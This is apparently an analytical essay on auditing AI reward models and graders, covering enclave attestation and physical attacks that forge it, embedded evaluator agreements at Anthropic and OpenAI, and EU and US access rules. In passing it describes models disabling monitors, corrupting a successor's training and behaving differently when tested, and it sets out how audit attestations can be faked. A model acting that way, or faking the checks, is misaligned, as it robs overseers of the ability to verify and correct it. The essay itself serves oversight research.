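An audit is safer if the analysis runs inside the enclave and only small results leave. To find out whether a reward model represents correctness, the auditor could send in labeled answers, have the enclave train a probe, and receive a single AUROC. For a steering test, the auditor could send in a direction and get back the average change in score. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface for such measurements, along with controls on what leaves the enclave. It describes the underlying enclave technology as ready for production, but someone still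 has to build and test the interface.

Small results work well when the auditor knows what to ask, but much of the work on activations is exploratory. Someone labeling a sparse autoencoder's features reads the passages that activate them, revises a label, and reads more passages. If each revision took as long to prepare and approve as the computation in the 2024 pilot, about 27 minutes, 100 revisions would take 45 hours of joint calls. The two sides could approve a family of tests at once, but the broader the family, the harder it is to be sure that no test in it leaks anything.

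*Auditor in a box* suggests running a trusted AI auditor inside a sealed machine, where it could look at everything but only its conclusions would come out. Both sides would have to agree on what the auditor may report and what happens if it makes a mistake. The auditor might also miss a lot, as single auditing agents did in Anthropic's experiments.

### Attacks on enclaves

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on enclaves that require physical access to the machine: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, the first two worked only on machines with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail also affects the latest enclave products from Intel and AMD. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for a comparable setup.

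Chuang and colleagues extracted the signing keys from an Intel machine that had passed as genuine and fully up to date. With those keys they could sign a false attestation for any software. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own, so that programs passed every check while running without protection. An auditor facing this attack would see a valid attestation for a grader that had never run.

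Intel and AMD published advisories, but both regard physical attacks as outside what these products are designed to stop, and leave physical security to whoever runs the data center. Intel also indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing chips with an update. AMD's *TDXRay* bulletin covers a method that tracks a program's memory use from outside the enclave. AMD says such techniques are already known and out of scope, and advises programmers to write code whose memory use doesn't depend on secrets.

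A developer that holds the machine could forge the attestation, and an auditor that holds it could extract the weights. The obvious remedy is to keep it in a data center that neither side controls. Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects have started to verify a machine's location, or to accept only specific chips known to be in secure places. Auditors could ask for the same safeguards.

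Ordinary software faults are a danger too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review of an AI service that Meta built on enclaves. The reviewers found 28 issues, including eight that might have let attackers bypass the privacy protections. Meta fixed the vulnerabilities. Attestation would not have revealed them, because it identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is safe.

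Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, thinks it is still unclear whether the security assumptions behind enclaves are acceptable for overseeing AI. For auditing a grader, whether they are acceptable depends on what the two sides are worried about. An enclave gives strong protection against carelessness, such as letting test answers leak into training data or failing to secure an auditor's server. It gives much less protection against a developer willing to tamper with hardware in its own building.

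### The grader that ran and the grader that trained

In the flattery audit, even a perfect attestation proves only that a grader with a certain hash produced the 0.8, not that the same grader scored the policy's answers during training. After OpenAI removed the reward signal behind the "goblin" habit, an auditor could have received a valid attestation for the remaining graders and found nothing wrong with them.

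As a simple check, the auditor could have the enclave rescore some saved answers from training and compare the results with the logged scores. If a reward model reproduces thousands of logged scores to several decimal places, it is very probably the version that produced the log. Rounding on different hardware could cause small differences, and a judge that samples its verdicts won't repeat them exactly, so the auditor would have to compare averages instead. A dishonest developer could defeat this check by rescoring the old answers with a repaired grader and replacing the log. To rule this out, the developer would have to deposit hashes of its graders and logs with a third party during training.

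A more thorough solution is to run the grader in an enclave throughout training. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such a design for an AI that assesses grant applications. The enclave signs each assessment before releasing it, and each one is recorded in a log that nobody can secretly edit. If a training grader used this design, every score would carry a signature tied to one version of the grader and one exact input. An auditor who could also read the saved inputs could see whether they included the policy's reasoning.

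Signed scores still don't show what the training code did with them, such as how much they counted toward the final reward. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes possible future hardware that could verify claims about training as well as test results, so that a developer could prove, for instance, that it ran certain tests at regular intervals. With current technology, the nearest equivalent would be to train the policy itself inside enclaves. Verma and Drean's figures suggest that this would make training 18% to 32% slower, but those figures come from supervised fine-tuning on single eight-GPU machines. Reinforcement learning also has to generate the policy's answers, and a large run spreads the work over many machines, so the slowdown could be quite different.

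## Evaluators on site and legal powers of access

An enclave suits tests that both sides can write down in advance. An evaluator working in the developer's offices can also follow up on surprises. If a week of reward logs is missing, they can ask the engineer who ran the job. A contract or a law determines whether they may open the files and tell anyone what was in them, and for AI developers it has so far nearly always been a contract.

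### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models.

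METR was the first to get this access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but it can't veto publication, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. No end date for the access is public.

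It is also not public whether the six can query reward models, open training environments or record activations. Parity with the risk-assessment team gives them this access only if that team has it, and people who write risk reports may never have needed to query a reward model. Amodei's mention of training pipelines suggests graders are in scope, but the pledge doesn't explicitly include them.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture will test that rule. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that no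 standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report, or who should pay them.

### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internals of neural networks). The four organizations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

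*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. Each evaluator gets the resources its assessment needs, which can include model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff.

| Evaluator and developer | Staff and duration | What is open | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people, no end date given | Internal tools and systems, much as for Anthropic's risk-assessment team | No veto, some redactions |
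| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems | Two reports, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not stated | Model internals, analyzed with Goodfire's own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
| METR at OpenAI | Not stated | Checkpoints, training and test attempts, and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | OpenAI's general terms |
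| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks, number of staff not stated | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, transcripts from past runs, safety documents | Redactions, and nothing about internal-only models |

The quoted terms don't name reward models or training environments for any of the four evaluators, so it isn't public whether either is in scope. Source code could include a checking program, and training data could include preference pairs. Only Goodfire's terms clearly cover activations, and the stated purpose is to monitor and debug training runs, so these are presumably the policy's activations.

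Apollo Research's assignment is the closest to an audit of graders. One of the four claims it will assess is that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's control. Suppose the model switched off a monitor in 50 saved attempts. The attempts alone wouldn't show whether training encouraged this. Apollo would also need their rewards and those of the other attempts in the same groups, because GRPO calculates advantages by comparing rewards within a group. If the 50 attempts scored well because they otherwise completed their tasks, Apollo would need the grader, or at least its instructions, to find out whether the grader could notice that the monitor had been switched off.

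METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run, and its access to training attempts is a good start. If the records include rewards and group memberships, METR could recheck accepted answers with a stronger verifier, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments. The quoted terms mention attempts and monitoring records but not rewards. Transluce may examine judges, because language models often score alignment tests, but these may not be the judges used to train the policy.

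### The gap between pledge and terms

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

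That may matter more for graders than for finished models. OpenAI began investigating the "goblin" habit because a safety researcher had noticed a few mentions. People tend to mention such things to each other long before anyone files a report, and an evaluator who sees only the records they request would have to know to ask about them.

Apollo's conversations with OpenAI employees are also restricted. According to NPR, if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that OpenAI had switched judges halfway through a run, Apollo would have to find the change in the logs or ask OpenAI to formally confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo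 could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may redact evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, while Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies the devices. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. The bar on publishing results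 about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because developers will often use their newest graders and training methods on those models first. The pilot starts in early December, and the two sides intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but considers them a retreat from Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience. That need not make the work less useful, since a developer can still use Goodfire's analysis to repair a grader, although the public may never learn what was wrong.

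OpenAI answers that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects these relationships to deepen. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and that the attestation process gives them a way to use what they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. None of this contradicts the criticism, because Altman had promised employee-like access and the terms don't provide it, although a gradual start is reasonable for a company that has never done this before.

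### What remains after redaction

METR's published findings from deep access to Anthropic suggest what a public report on a grader might look like. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

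An earlier exercise had gone better in this respect. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Except where the report noted otherwise, they removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The later assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and much of the evidence for that is information a competitor would want. The same is probably true of much of the evidence about graders.

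METR disagreed with its host, Anthropic, despite redaction. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It based this partly on a private version of the risk report.

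Readers can't check such a judgment themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a particular problem in AI because the field has no settled way to measure the risk of losing control. Companies report results on alignment tests, for example, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. When an accountant signs off on a company's books, readers know roughly what rules the accountant applied. An evaluator who reports that a reward model is "acceptably robust" has no comparable rules to cite, so readers need the false positive rates, the sample sizes and the attacks tried.

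The UK House of Commons committee on business and trade has since tried to get the missing evidence. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic about METR's redacted report on November 27. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report because it could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard to verify.

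In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that material can be withheld from publication and still be shared with a committee that can read it in private. So far these are only requests. Commons committees have a formal power to send for papers but few practical means of enforcing it, especially against a company whose records are abroad.

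### Three older arrangements

Governments have faced the same problem with census records, telephone equipment and banks.

The US Census Bureau lets approved researchers analyze individual records at secure research data centers. Researchers swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality and can be imprisoned for up to five years for breaking it. They can run almost any analysis their approved project covers, but may take away only results that the bureau has reviewed for disclosure risk. An auditor would want a similar arrangement for preference records, which contain both useful patterns and private details.

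The system has two weaknesses that an AI developer could easily reproduce. Approval can take many months, and projects that use census records must benefit the bureau's own programs, so the data's owner has a say in which questions researchers ask. Output review is also harder than it looks. Bureau staff tried to rebuild individual records from the ordinary tables published after the 2010 census, and 46% of the rebuilt records exactly matched a real person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Those tables didn't come from the research centers, but overlapping averages in a flattery audit pose the same danger.

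In 2010 the Chinese equipment maker Huawei opened a center in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff could inspect the source code of products used in British telephone networks. Huawei owned and paid for it. From 2014 an oversight board, chaired by a senior official from Britain's signals intelligence service, checked the center's independence and published a yearly report. The inspectors gave details of vulnerabilities to the network operators and the government, while the public got a summary.

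The inspectors found many faults. The board's 2019 report describes one product that contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common security library. But for years the inspectors could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in the networks, because Huawei's build process didn't reliably turn the same source into the same program. An auditor with a grader's weights has the same problem if the developer can't show which version scored the policy. The board also reported that Huawei had made no material progress on faults the board had raised the year before, and access to the code gave the inspectors no power to make anyone fix them. In 2020 the government decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks, mainly in response to American sanctions on the company's chip supply.

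**Resident bank examiners.** Amodei cites bank supervision as the precedent for his pledge. Large American banks have government examiners on their premises all year. The law entitles examiners to inspect all of a bank's affairs, so the bank can't narrow the scope or end the arrangement. Most of their findings are confidential, though, and neither the examiners nor the bank may normally publish them.

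The failure at Wells Fargo is especially instructive for anyone interested in graders. The bank rewarded staff for the number of products they sold, and employees responded by opening possibly two million accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2017 its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, reviewed its own conduct and found that its examiners knew in early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the incentive scheme, but had no record of following them up. The examiners had full access, strong legal powers and the right evidence, yet the scheme went on for years. A requirement to respond to each serious finding by a fixed date might have done more than broader access.

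On-site evaluators may also become too familiar with the company they evaluate. David Beim, a finance professor who reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision in 2009, concluded that examiners had become too deferential to the banks they worked in. Gyges raises a similar objection to METR, which acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. He argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants. He also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there.

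METR's published disagreement over the early-warning threshold is some evidence against the worry about deference. But Anthropic could still revoke access after publishing a pledge to maintain it, whereas a bank that locked out its examiners would be breaking the law.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that gives a public body a right to examine advanced AI models. Under Article 92, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check compliance when the developer's documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work and can demand access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of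 its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

The right of access covers "the general-purpose AI model concerned". The Act defines such a model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own systems. A reward model returns a single number, so it would hardly qualify, and a checking program isn't a general-purpose model. A judge could qualify if the developer also sells the same model to the public, but the Commission would then be examining it as a product and might never see the marking instructions that turned it into a grader.

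The words "source code" in Article 92 could be read broadly to cover the code that trained the model, including the reward formula and any checking programs, or narrowly to cover only the code that runs the finished model. The article leaves the practical arrangements, including how the Commission selects experts, to implementing rules, but those rules can't extend access to anything the article doesn't cover.

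Article 91 is a surer route to graders. It allows the Commission to demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to describe the training process and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, an honest description has to include the grader. The Commission could therefore ask a developer such as OpenAI for the rubric behind a particular reward signal. However, it would need a different power to run matched pairs through the grader, because this request would only get it a document.

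The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes into more detail about access. Developers choose whether to sign it, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so. Appendix 3 of its safety chapter requires signatories to give the people who evaluate their riskiest models:

- adequate access to the model, including activations, gradients and logits where appropriate, and to the version with the fewest safeguards
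- information such as the system prompt, relevant training data and past test results
- enough time, with 20 business days as a guide for most evaluations
- enough computing power, staff and engineering support

Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or they have searched properly and found nobody qualified.

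That list covers four of the five tiers of access used here for graders, including activations and gradients, which most outside evaluators have never had. But the Code applies the list to the released model. Relevant training data might include preference pairs or scored attempts, which would let an evaluator look for a bias in what the graders rewarded. An evaluator who wanted the reward model itself would have to argue that access to it was necessary to assess a risk of the released model. This argument is strong when the risk is that training taught the model to deceive, because scores and transcripts may not explain why deception was rewarded. The developer decides whether to accept the argument, though the AI Office can later ask it to justify the decision.

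### Proposals in the United States

American developers have no comparable federal duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to state to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but it does not give those evaluators a right to enter or inspect anything.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only one, the SAFE AI Act, would station government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft, with a single Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

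Putting evaluators inside a company would bring them closer to its graders than the EU's powers over a finished model do, but it would not by itself entitle them to look inside one. OpenAI's agreements already put people on site who can access only a list of approved systems, and a statute could set the same limit. If Congress wants government evaluators to have access to graders, the simplest solution is to define what they may inspect as including the exact versions of the reward models, judges, checking programs and training environments that the developer used to build a covered model.

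An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closer to that wording. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and require developers to provide, on request, an advanced system's code, training data and weights, along with detailed information about how they trained it. That information would naturally include the graders. This bill has not become law either.

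### The case for equal access

Apollo Research wants a simpler standard than a list of systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's. Until recently they often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo gives three reasons why that is too little:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while the developer uses a model internally, long before release. A misaligned model might, for example, try to corrupt the training of its successor.
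- Many risks depend on the company's procedures and monitoring as much as on the model.
- Models increasingly recognize tests and may behave differently in them.

Apollo argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The proposal to assess whole training runs follows from the same reasoning.

The first two reasons apply directly to graders. Developers use a grader before release, and it may no longer be available when an outside evaluator starts work. The error that exposed reasoning to Anthropic's reward code was a procedural failure. The third reason is weaker here because graders aren't normally trained to notice tests or hide their faults.

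A rule of equal access is also more practical than a list of what outsiders may see, because lists go out of date. A 2024 contract that offered "the model and its evaluation results" would have missed the training environments that now do much to shape a model. Under equal access, outsiders could use a new internal tool for searching reward logs as soon as the developer's own evaluators got it. If a developer refused a request, outsiders could simply ask whether its own staff can see the material.

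Developers object mainly because access could expose confidential information. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. OpenAI screens evaluators for security risks and conflicts of interest. These concerns are reasonable. METR now works inside both companies, which adds to the risk of a leak between rivals. Partly for this reason, OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The two security incidents that METR disclosed in August will also make developers more cautious.

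Working on site partly answers the objection, because evaluators use the developer's own devices and the developer can log what they open. Evaluators could still remember short secrets, but so can employees, who often leave for competitors. Anthropic showed METR the evidence but then refused to let the public or a parliamentary committee see much of it, which suggests that the fear of helping rivals limits publication more than access.

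Apollo has accepted less than it asked for. Its pilot at OpenAI has "scoped rules of access" and is described in its title as only a step towards embedded evaluation. Even full parity with employees might not be enough for an audit of graders, because it depends on which employees are the standard. At many companies, the people who assess a model's safety are not the people who build its reward models. If the safety team has never been able to query a reward model, outsiders with the same access as that team can't query it either. An audit of graders would need parity with the engineers who run the training.
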